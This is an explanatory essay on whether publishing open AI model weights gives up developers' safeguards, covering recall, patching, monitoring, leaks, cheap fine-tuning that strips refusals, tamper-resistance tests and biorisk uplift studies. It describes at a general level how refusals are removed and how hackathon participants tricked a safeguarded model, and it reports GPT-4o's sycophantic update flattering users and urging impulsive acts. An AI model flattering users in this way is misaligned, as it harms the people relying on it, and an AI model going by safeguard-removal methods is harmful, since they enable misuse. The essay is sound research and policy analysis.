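# The argument that publishing an AI model's weights permanently gives up its safeguards against misuse

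## What a developer can no longer do once the weights are public

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what the model does. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and let people use these hosted models through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Some researchers in AI safety and governance argue that publishing weights permanently gives up a developer's safeguards against misuse, because the developer can no longer recall the model, fix the copies in circulation, see what people do with them or cut off anyone's access.

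Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. They also filter its inputs and outputs, monitor for abuse, and ban accounts. These other protections run on the developer's servers, so someone who runs the weights elsewhere can leave them out. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, can remove them at a fraction of the cost of the original training.

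Anyone who downloads the weights also avoids paying for training, the expensive part of the work. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on training the largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight language model from July 2023. Renting the processors to run it cost about $4 an hour. The file was about 129 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary external drive.

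Many people loosely call models with public weights "open source". In software, the term has had a fixed definition since 1998, which sets ten criteria for a licence, including free access to the source code and no discrimination against groups or fields of use. Llama 2 does not meet them, because its licence bars companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using it commercially and bars everyone from using its outputs to train other large language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, has criticised Meta's label as misleading. A model also has more parts than a program does (architecture, training code, training data, weights, and the code that runs it), and a developer can publish some and keep the rest. The weights and architecture matter most for misuse, since the code to run them is easy to write. Seger and colleagues therefore disregard licences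 and use "open-source" for any model whose architecture and trained weights are free to download.

### The thesis of 2023

Seger worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and her twenty-one co-authors came from there and from universities and institutes including Cambridge, Harvard and Mila in Montreal. According to a notice in the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. They wrote about "highly capable" foundation models. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, and they define a highly capable one as performing well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They deliberately avoided the more common word "frontier" because the frontier moves, and a model that has fallen behind it may still be able to do serious damage.

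The authors wrote that open-sourcing had so far brought substantial net benefits for most software and AI development. But they argued that some highly capable models of the near future might carry risks extreme enough to outweigh those benefits, and that developers should not publish these models, "at least not initially". By extreme risks they meant significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, for instance through biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. A model too dangerous to publish at first might become safe to publish later, once society had better defences. The authors thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that level of risk, but they advised everyone to plan as if the next generation could.

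That last judgement is now dated. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers of closed models now report systems approaching critical risk thresholds, and cited estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. Whether any published model has reached those thresholds has to be settled by testing. The developer gives up the same powers however capable the model is, although the loss matters less when the model is weak.

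### Recalling, patching, watching, banning

A company that hosts a model can recall it by taking it offline. After publishing the weights, a company can still take down the download page, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model harder to get. But open release has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it, because the copies already on other people's machines keep working and their owners can pass them on.

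The developer of an open-weight model can still release a corrected version to everyone, but it cannot make anyone install it. Ordinary open-source software already has this problem. Downstream developers and users more often than not fail to apply patches, either because they do not know that one exists or because the new version conflicts with something else on their system. Seger and colleagues argue that incentives make the problem worse for AI models. A software patch usually fixes a vulnerability that someone could use to harm the user, so the user gains by installing it, whereas a safety patch for a model usually removes an ability. Their example is a person who uses an image generator to make nude art. An update that blocks nudity makes the product worse for that person, who then has a reason to stay on the old version and perhaps to keep quiet about its flaws. Malicious users have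 the strongest reason to do so, because they want to exploit the flaw.

Under this argument, patches for open-weight models are still useful to cooperative users. A bank that runs such a model for customer service, for example, wants the safer version and will probably install it. But the developer can no longer constrain uncooperative users, who are the ones the safeguards were for.

The third power is seeing what users do. Every request to a hosted model passes through servers that the developer controls. The developer can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and, if it sells fine-tuning through its API, inspect the examples that customers submit. When someone runs a model on their own machine, the developer gets no such record. Without that record, the developer cannot tell whom to ban, so it loses the fourth power as well. It is also unclear how a ban could work on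 a file that the user already has.

A developer that can no longer ban users can still restrict use through a licence, as some do, but Seger and colleagues considered this a weak defence. Breaches are hard to trace once anybody can download the model, and someone who intends to cause serious harm will not worry about breaking a licence. The terms may still restrain a company with assets and a reputation, though even then responsibility can be hard to trace. An open-weight model often passes through many parties and several jurisdictions before it reaches its final user, and Casper and colleagues point out that any of those parties can introduce harmful behaviour, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable.

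Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, give a longer list of what a host can do, adding rate limits and investigating abuse after the fact. They also note that a developer loses each of these powers "with respect to that copy". A developer that publishes weights and also sells access to the same model keeps full control over the service, but a misuser doesn't need to go through that service.

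Hardly anyone disputes this part of the argument. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists five distinctive properties of open-weight models, taken from a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who are sceptical about how much danger publication adds. Three are attractions: broader access, greater customisability, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally. The other two are that the developer cannot rescind access and cannot monitor or moderate use. Developers concede the point about their own products too. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, published with its open-weight models in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around refusals, and that it would then have no way to add mitigations or "to revoke access".

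### A flaw found a month after release

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds nothing alarming and releases it. A month later, an outside researcher discovers that the model gives real help with something dangerous if asked in a certain way.

If the model is hosted, the developer can start responding to a newly discovered flaw the same day. It can change the standing instructions that accompany every conversation or add a filter, then restore the previous version while it works on a lasting repair. If it has kept records, it can search them for people who found the flaw earlier and close their accounts. Every user gets the repaired version and cannot opt out.

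OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes something like this from April 2025, over a different sort of flaw. The company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours and was complete roughly four days after the rollout had finished.

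If the same flaw is discovered in an open-weight model, the developer can post a corrected version, warn the public and ask download sites to remove the old one, but this doesn't change the copies that people made during the month. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it published in August 2025. When they wrote, that model was being downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in four days or at any later point. The developer must also decide whether to announce the flaw, which is an awkward choice. Honest operators need to know about it to guard against it, but everyone else with an old copy would also learn what their copy can do.

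The two cases also differ in the kind of harm involved. GPT-4o's fault was in its temperament and mostly harmed the people using it, whereas the argument about weights concerns users who set out to harm others. Nobody has shown that gpt-oss-120b has needed a recall. Before publishing it, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to behave as badly as possible and concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high biological or cyber capability. The comparison therefore shows what OpenAI can no longer do after publishing a model's weights, but it isn't evidence that publishing them has caused harm.

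Before OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update, it tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. When OpenAI rolled the update back, those users lost it along with everyone else. If the flattering version had been a file on their own computers, many of them would have had no reason to give it up for a patched one.

### Copies that outlived a withdrawal

Weights can also become public without the developer deciding to publish them. In February 2023 Meta gave the first LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, to selected researchers, whose applications it approved case by case. The weights leaked about a week later. CyberScoop reported that someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan and that copies were spreading by torrent, a way of passing files directly between users' computers that leaves no central server to shut down. Seger and colleagues concluded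 from this that such leaks are likely to be frequent, because the files are fairly small and people can share them without leaving a trace. A developer of hosted models therefore keeps the powers described above only as long as the weights stay secret.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and put it back up on GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a commercial hosting company, had begun offering it almost as soon as it appeared, and kept offering it under another name after Microsoft withdrew the original. Microsoft acted about as fast as a developer can, but it was too late to recall the model. Nobody had shown WizardLM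 2 to be dangerous, however.

In 2026 Microsoft removed a model called Mage-Flow from Hugging Face, and a user with no connection to the company uploaded an unchanged archived copy. The notice on Hugging Face's *Mage-Flow* page cites the model's original MIT licence, which permits redistribution. Microsoft had therefore chosen terms that allowed others to make the model available again after the company withdrew it.

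### What hosts see, and what anyone can see of open weights

The claim that developers can no longer see how a model is used needs more qualification than the claim that they can't recall it. Companies that host models don't see everything users do with them, and some use of open-weight models can still be observed.

*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 survey of privately run AI servers by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, briefly describes how large providers look for abuse of the models they host. They employ security and fraud teams, limit how fast customers can send requests and run systems to detect abuse. They have reported criminal groups and state-sponsored actors using their platforms for spam, phishing, disinformation and network intrusion, and they can close the accounts responsible. They can do all of this only because the traffic passes through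 their systems. But their reports cover only the misuse they noticed, with no figure for what they missed, and a banned user can try again under another name or move to an open-weight model.

Hosting a model does not prevent serious misuse, either. In October 2026, the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* referred to a disclosure a month earlier that people had used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model, in ways that could support work on biological weapons. And OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because it had misread its evidence. Its prelaunch tests did not include one for sycophancy, and its other measurements looked good. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company overruled them. Control over the servers did not prevent the mistake, but it did let OpenAI notice it within three days and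 reverse it.

The most obvious outside measure of an open-weight model's use is its download count, but this doesn't show who downloaded the model or what they did with it. Ten downloads may all come from the same company. Hosting companies know more. Many people use open-weight models through a commercial service, whose operator can monitor and ban customers much as OpenAI can. This is a real check on some use, but the hosting company controls it rather than the developer, and users who dislike it can run the model on a machine they rent or buy.

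SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that maps the internet, to look for some of those private machines. They scanned for computers running Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own hardware. Ollama by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and the scan looked for machines where someone had done this. Over 293 days the researchers found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Most came and went, and more than a third appeared only once. The 13 per cent that appeared in more than a hundred observations accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations.

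The scanners could tell from outside which models a machine offered; the most common were from the Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 families. Nearly half of the machines advertised the ability to operate other software as well as produce text. In some cases the scanners could also read the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives to a model. At least 201 machines, about one in 870, had a stock "uncensored" prompt written to switch off the model's restraint. There may have been more, since many prompts could not be read. Vicens's Reuters report on the same survey, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, gives a broader measure: the researchers could read the prompts of roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harmful activity.

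It is easy to read too much or too little harm into these figures. A prompt that could enable harm does not prove that harm occurred, and the scans did not show what people asked the models or what they did with the answers. The sample also includes only machines that their owners had left open to the internet, many of them probably by accident. A careful criminal would keep the default setting and never appear in it. The survey therefore gives a minimum for how much unsupervised use exists, but very little idea of how much of it is malicious. A host with access to its own logs could at least begin to estimate that share.

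Finding a machine also does not guarantee that anyone can stop its misuse. SentinelLABS could not determine what kind of network 16 to 19 per cent of the machines belonged to, depending on the classification method. A large company can switch off a machine in its own data centre. Many of the others were on home connections or small rented servers, and a security team that finds one of these being misused often has no contract with the owner and no legal authority to intervene.

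## How easily safeguards are removed: the MIT study and later tests

If removing a model's trained refusals took rare skill or a large budget, they would still hinder most would-be misusers after a developer published the weights. In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, released the best-known early test of how hard refusals are to remove. Their paper, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, described a hackathon at MIT in which volunteers pretended to be bioterrorists and asked a language model for help.

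### The hackathon

The 17 participants came from the Boston area and ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each used two versions of Llama-2-70B, at the time the largest language model with public weights. One was Meta's version, with its safeguards in place. Outside developers had fine-tuned the other to answer any request, and the researchers had trained it a little further on virology papers. The participants had to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus, and they could also search the web. The researchers chose this virus because it once killed tens of millions of people but would probably not spread today, since most people have some immunity to its descendants.

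Participants also had to state as plainly as possible that they intended to kill people. No real terrorist would do this, but the researchers wanted to learn about future models. In 2023, a user could often get dangerous information out of a safeguarded model by asking in an innocent way. Gopal and colleagues assumed that developers would eventually close such gaps, so that a future hosted model would refuse every dangerous request however the user phrased it. They had no such model to test, but Llama 2 already refused requests that announced a plan to kill people. If participants made only those requests, it would behave much as a model with near-perfect refusals would. Testing the altered version would then show what happened to those refusals after someone changed the weights. The researchers simply extrapolated to account for future models having more knowledge than Llama 2.

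This stand-in copies how a well-safeguarded model would behave but not how its developer would have built the safeguards, and safeguards built differently might be harder to remove.

Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely. Meta's version almost always refused their requests, and after one refusal it often rejected later questions that sounded less alarming. The altered version nearly always tried to help, though its replies often began with a statement that the request was unethical or illegal. One participant used the altered version's advice to trick Meta's version into answering. All but one participant said the altered version was much more helpful.

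How useful this help was is harder to judge. The researchers wrote a private checklist of the information someone would need and compared the chat logs with it. Nobody obtained enough in the one to three hours available, though one person came very close. Several participants learned that the project would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. They also lost a lot of time to the model's errors, including references to papers that did not exist.

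Where participants had missed something, the researchers questioned the altered model, and each time it could supply the answer if they asked the right question. They reported that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. That is a demanding condition, because a person who can spot a language model's errors in virology already knows a good deal of virology, and the researchers were mainly worried about people who don't.

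### Two hundred dollars against several million

Meta reported that training Llama-2-70B took about 1.72 million processor-hours. Gopal and colleagues estimated that this would cost roughly $3 million to $6 million, based on a rental price of $15 to $25 an hour for a server with eight processors. The fine-tuning that produced the uncensored variant cost about $200, so training the model cost between 15,000 and 30,000 times as much as removing its refusals. Seger and colleagues' lower estimate of the training cost still gives a ratio of at least 8,500 to one.

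The researchers' own additional training on virology papers cost about $20 and made no appreciable difference to the model's accuracy or abilities. In this case, cheap fine-tuning changed what the model would output but added little to its knowledge. Most of any useful knowledge in the altered version came from the training that Meta paid for.

Most people who want an altered model don't need to spend the $200, because they can download one someone else has made. An uncensored version of the smallest Llama 2 model appeared online within two days of Meta's release. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that by May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with their refusals removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The article also mentions legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and simulations of terrorist attacks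 for law enforcement, so the count shows that these models are easy to find but doesn't measure how many people misuse them.

### What the hackathon left open

Jeff Kaufman (2023) argued in a personal blog post, *Public Weights?*, that the paper was unclear about which of two points it was meant to make. The first was that publishing weights is dangerous because others can easily remove the safeguards, and the second was that current models, once stripped of their safeguards, already help people towards causing a pandemic. Kaufman worked at SecureBio alongside some of the authors and shared their worry about future models. He thought the paper demonstrated the first point pretty well, but noted that the authors could have checked whether the altered model would answer by asking it themselves. By running a hackathon, they seemed to be addressing the second point, and for that they needed a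 comparison group working without a language model.

Without such a group, the study cannot measure uplift, which is the improvement in a person's ability to do a harmful task when a model helps. The participants had web access, and the authors acknowledge that online sources and scientific publications contain enough information to map out several feasible routes. Some of what the participants found might have turned up in an ordinary search. Comparing the two versions of Llama 2 doesn't solve this, because the safeguarded version was refusing to help, and someone whom it refused would presumably go and look elsewhere. Kaufman's own guess was that people without a model would do quite a bit worse. A prediction market that he cited put the chance of that result at only 17 per cent. (RAND, a research organisation, has since compared teams that had a language model with teams that had only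 the internet.)

Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They claimed that the model helps people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, by summarising difficult material and sparing them a search through many sources. They did not claim that it gave out information unavailable elsewhere. People routinely ask language models things they could look up, and in the authors' words, "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." This is plausible, and it would matter if more people attempted an attack because a model had made it look achievable. But it is also a claim about uplift, and a comparison group could have tested at least the part about speed.

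The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. For about $200, outside developers turned a model that refused almost all openly malicious requests into one that tried to answer nearly all of them, but the study did not establish how much those answers helped.

### Defences that outside testers broke

The paper's abstract also warns of the consequences of publishing the weights of more capable models "no matter how robustly safeguarded" they are. This warning covers every possible safeguard, while the hackathon involved only Llama 2's. Other researchers have since tried to build safeguards that take more effort to undo, a property called tamper resistance. They usually measure this effort in fine-tuning steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.

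A handful of fine-tuning steps can remove a model's ordinary refusals. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that withstood hundreds of steps, in tests against up to 26 different attacks. The team, which included researchers from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), called its method TAR. During training, TAR simulates an attempt to fine-tune the safeguard away, measures how much of the unwanted ability has returned, and adjusts the original weights so that less of it will return the next time. The team considered only attackers who would spend much less than the cost of the original training, since anyone with a bigger budget could train their own model without safeguards.

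The result did not hold up well. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google (2024) re-tested TAR and a similar defence on the models that the defences' developers had published. By then, TAR was claimed to withstand as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The re-tests used only the kinds of attack that each defence was supposed to stop, but small changes to the test could still make both fail. Sometimes random variation between runs was enough.

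Qi and colleagues credited both teams with early progress and accepted that such defences might still make attacks harder, but they worried more that overstated results would give policymakers and developers a false sense of security. They wanted claims about AI safeguards to be as specific as the ratings given to safes. A "TL-15" safe, for example, has withstood an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't mean that the safe is impossible to open. Casper and colleagues later found the same gap between claims and performance across the field. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams test them.

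In August 2026 a team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, presented *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a broader test that subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, some of them harmless in intent. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five had extra defences. The team scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, some models looked dangerous even though tampering had made them nearly useless; one model's score on the general test fell from 59 per cent to 18 per cent.

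The team defeated the safeguards of all 21 models. Under the most effective attack, each scored above 0.74. Some scores were already high, including 0.64 for one Mistral model before any tampering, so the figure partly reflects weak original safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals, so a company adapting a model for its own business can damage the safeguards by accident. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 but greatly reduced performance on the general test, from about 0.45 for the undefended model to about 0.18.

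Most of the tested models had no more than 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), but two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion, were about as easy to tamper with. The test also covered only safeguards that make a model refuse requests. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models, and called open-weight models essential to research and accountability.

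### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals and defences like TAR are meant to block something the model has already learned. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a list of keywords to flag documents and, in one version, a small classifier to review some of those flagged. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The strictest version removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training, many of them harmless, yet the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

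The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the filter had removed. That was more than ten times what the earlier defences in the comparison could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid a rival defence. These results are much better evidence for durable safeguards than anything from 2024.

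However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it, for instance in a document. Adding a second type of defence helped, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. They observed that a person who can find the right documents could also read them without a model, so the model might add little in such cases. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, and the same may be true of models. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this on large models.

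Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It can remove precise scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but it has not reliably removed general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. A biology filter would not stop a model from writing scam emails. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and it is unclear whether a filter could remove what helps attackers without hurting defenders. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also fairly weak, handled only text and had no training as chatbots. The researchers measured the models' knowledge with harmless test questions that stood in for the dangerous material.

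Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning does not cost much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that someone could undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100. They assumed that one full fine-tuning run would take about ten hours on a single high-end processor, at $5 an hour. The same run on a model the size of Llama-2-70B would need roughly ten times as much computing, which suggests a cost of about $500. Both figures assume that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to use it. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers would lack one or the other, and these may be bigger obstacles than the price.

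The same researchers, including Lennart Justen, a co-author of the MIT study, ran their own experiment on models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They left virus proteins out of the training data. The resulting models did worse on virus proteins and about as well as before on others, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model (3 billion parameters).

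In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by using some of the removed documents to push the model away from the unwanted subject at intervals throughout its original training. They chose medicine as a harmless subject to suppress. In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, the method required an attacker to use 20 times as much fine-tuning text as filtering alone did to reach the medical performance of an unfiltered model. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may keep growing with size. Even so, the attacker needed only about 2.1 million tokens for the largest model, roughly 0.01 per cent of the text originally used to train it.

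### Whether size protects the largest models

The most capable open-weight models are far larger than almost all of those in these experiments, which could make tampering harder. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes large open-weight models. They accept that users can strip out safeguards, but they expect this risk to come mainly from well-resourced actors because running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

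This is a fair correction to the $200 figure, which nobody should apply to a model many times the size of Llama 2. But it gives less protection once somebody has removed the safeguards because, as Tse and colleagues also note, a single altered version can reach many people. Those people would still need powerful hardware to run it, but they would not need to know how to remove the safeguards themselves.

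Developers could measure how well a model resists tampering before publishing it, but few report doing so. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test. In their view, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them sufficiently burdensome. Nobody yet knows whether developers can make it burdensome enough to stop a serious attacker.

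## Whether publishing weights adds to the danger

A developer that publishes weights gives up control of the model, and other people can cheaply remove its refusals. This leads to harm only if someone wants to hurt people, can act on what the model tells them, and gets help from it that they could not easily have found elsewhere. Most of the dispute is about the last condition.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use the term "marginal risk" for the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already allow. Most of the 25 authors were from universities and non-profits, but a few worked at organisations that publish open-weight models, including Meta and EleutherAI.

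How much danger publishing weights adds depends heavily on what people can already use instead. Suppose someone wants information about a dangerous virus. If a search engine can supply it, the model may save time but adds no new knowledge. If an older open-weight model already answers the question, a new release adds only what it does better. If a hosted model answers when the user words the request innocently, the user doesn't need the weights. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

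"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for anyone claiming a risk: describe the threat and who would carry it out, estimate the existing risk, describe existing defences, show how much risk open models add (the marginal risk), consider how easily society could defend against that addition, and state the uncertainties. The paper assessed seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse and judged that only one fully covered every step. It found no evidence of marginal risk in the MIT study of Llama 2 or in Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks.

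Kapoor and colleagues concluded that there was too little research to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, which doesn't mean the risk is small. They also acknowledged that their framework can't weigh risks against benefits or anticipate dangers nobody has thought of.

### Whether publication favours attackers or defenders

Supporters of open release also argue that it helps defenders more than attackers, as it often does in software. Seger and colleagues replied using a set of factors from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which covers AI research generally. When that paper was written, OpenAI had recently delayed publishing the full weights of GPT-2, an early text generator, and critics of the delay were borrowing arguments from computer security.

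Publication matters less if attackers and defenders would both have obtained the same thing anyway. Software flaws are fairly easy to find, so a hacker may already know about one that a researcher is preparing to disclose. But few attackers could train a large AI model, while the defenders are often large technology companies, which are much more likely to have an equivalent model already.

People also have to be able to use what they receive. Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to be most helpful to people who have the skill to apply the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model.

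The other factors are how many more people will work on a defence, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. But misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change. A detector might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it widely could mean monitoring everyone's calls. Seger and colleagues add that researchers understand too little about how advanced models work internally to locate the source of a fault reliably, and that repairs tend to be incomplete. Users of open-weight models can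 also ignore these repairs.

Shevlane and Dafoe "tentatively" argued that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would harm security more than it helped. Seger and colleagues extended this argument to more capable models. They also called their conclusion "tentative", because the balance of harm and benefit depends on the model, its use and the components released, and because defences may improve.

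The argument makes a good case that AI developers can't simply rely on the experience of open-source software, but it doesn't show that any particular release would do more harm than good. It applies better to impersonation and disinformation than to hacking, where defenders can repair the code. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But they assumed that defenders would keep getting the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

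### RAND's biological studies

Some of the most careful tests of AI misuse concern biological weapons. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, compared attack planning with and without a language model, which the MIT study had not done. Twelve teams of three researchers each planned an attack on behalf of one of four invented groups, such as a doomsday cult. For each group, one team had only the internet, while two also had a language model. The study used two unnamed models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person.

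Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Because an attack needs both its biological and operational parts to work, Mouton and colleagues combined each plan's two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root. A plan with a 9 and a 1 would get 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5. Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one, a difference small enough that it could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached the range labeled satisfactory.

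Only four teams worked without a model, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added three more teams, all with a model. Two had little experience with biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards, and its plan ranked first, although fewer experts scored it. Its advantage in biology came mainly from reading scientific papers diligently.

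One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. A version without refusals might have helped them more. But the other model was more willing to answer, and its users scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, perhaps because they had to check its mistakes. The result is weak evidence about what a more capable model would do without safeguards.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, from late 2024, likewise found no good evidence that the language models then available meaningfully increased the risk beyond that from internet access. It also pointed out that an attack takes more than information, since someone still has to produce, test and release a biological agent.

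Brent and McKelvey (2025) were much more worried in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published on the last day of 2025. They questioned the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and the hosted models ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. They reported that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus, a task they considered a fair test case for other dangerous viruses. They also argued that safety assessments place too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive.

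This paper does not overturn the 2024 result, because Brent and McKelvey judged the models' answers, whereas Mouton and colleagues compared people with and without access to a model. Accurate answers are worrying, but they don't show how much better a person would do with them than with the internet alone. Meta can't withdraw the Llama model that gave this guidance, but two hosted models gave it too, so an attacker at the time did not need public weights.

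RAND has since studied AI agents, which can operate other software. In June 2026, Lee, Worland and colleagues reported in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that the seven agents they evaluated could take the first steps in using specialised biological software. They thought this could reduce the expertise needed to use such tools, and called for tests of whether agents can also produce designs with them.

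### What novices achieved with a model

Two larger trials have measured uplift directly, and their results at first seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took, though the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

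The sample was fairly small. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without a model, and 47 people with technical training did the coding tasks. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their help, so many participants were not making full use of the models' abilities.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them.

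So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out that models more than doubled the completion rate. People with models got further at almost every intermediate stage. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

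Together, the trials suggest that the models of mid-2025 helped novices far more with answering questions than with doing the work. This counts against Brent and McKelvey's view of tacit knowledge, although a determined attacker might persist longer than a student in a trial. The trials also don't show how much newer models would help.

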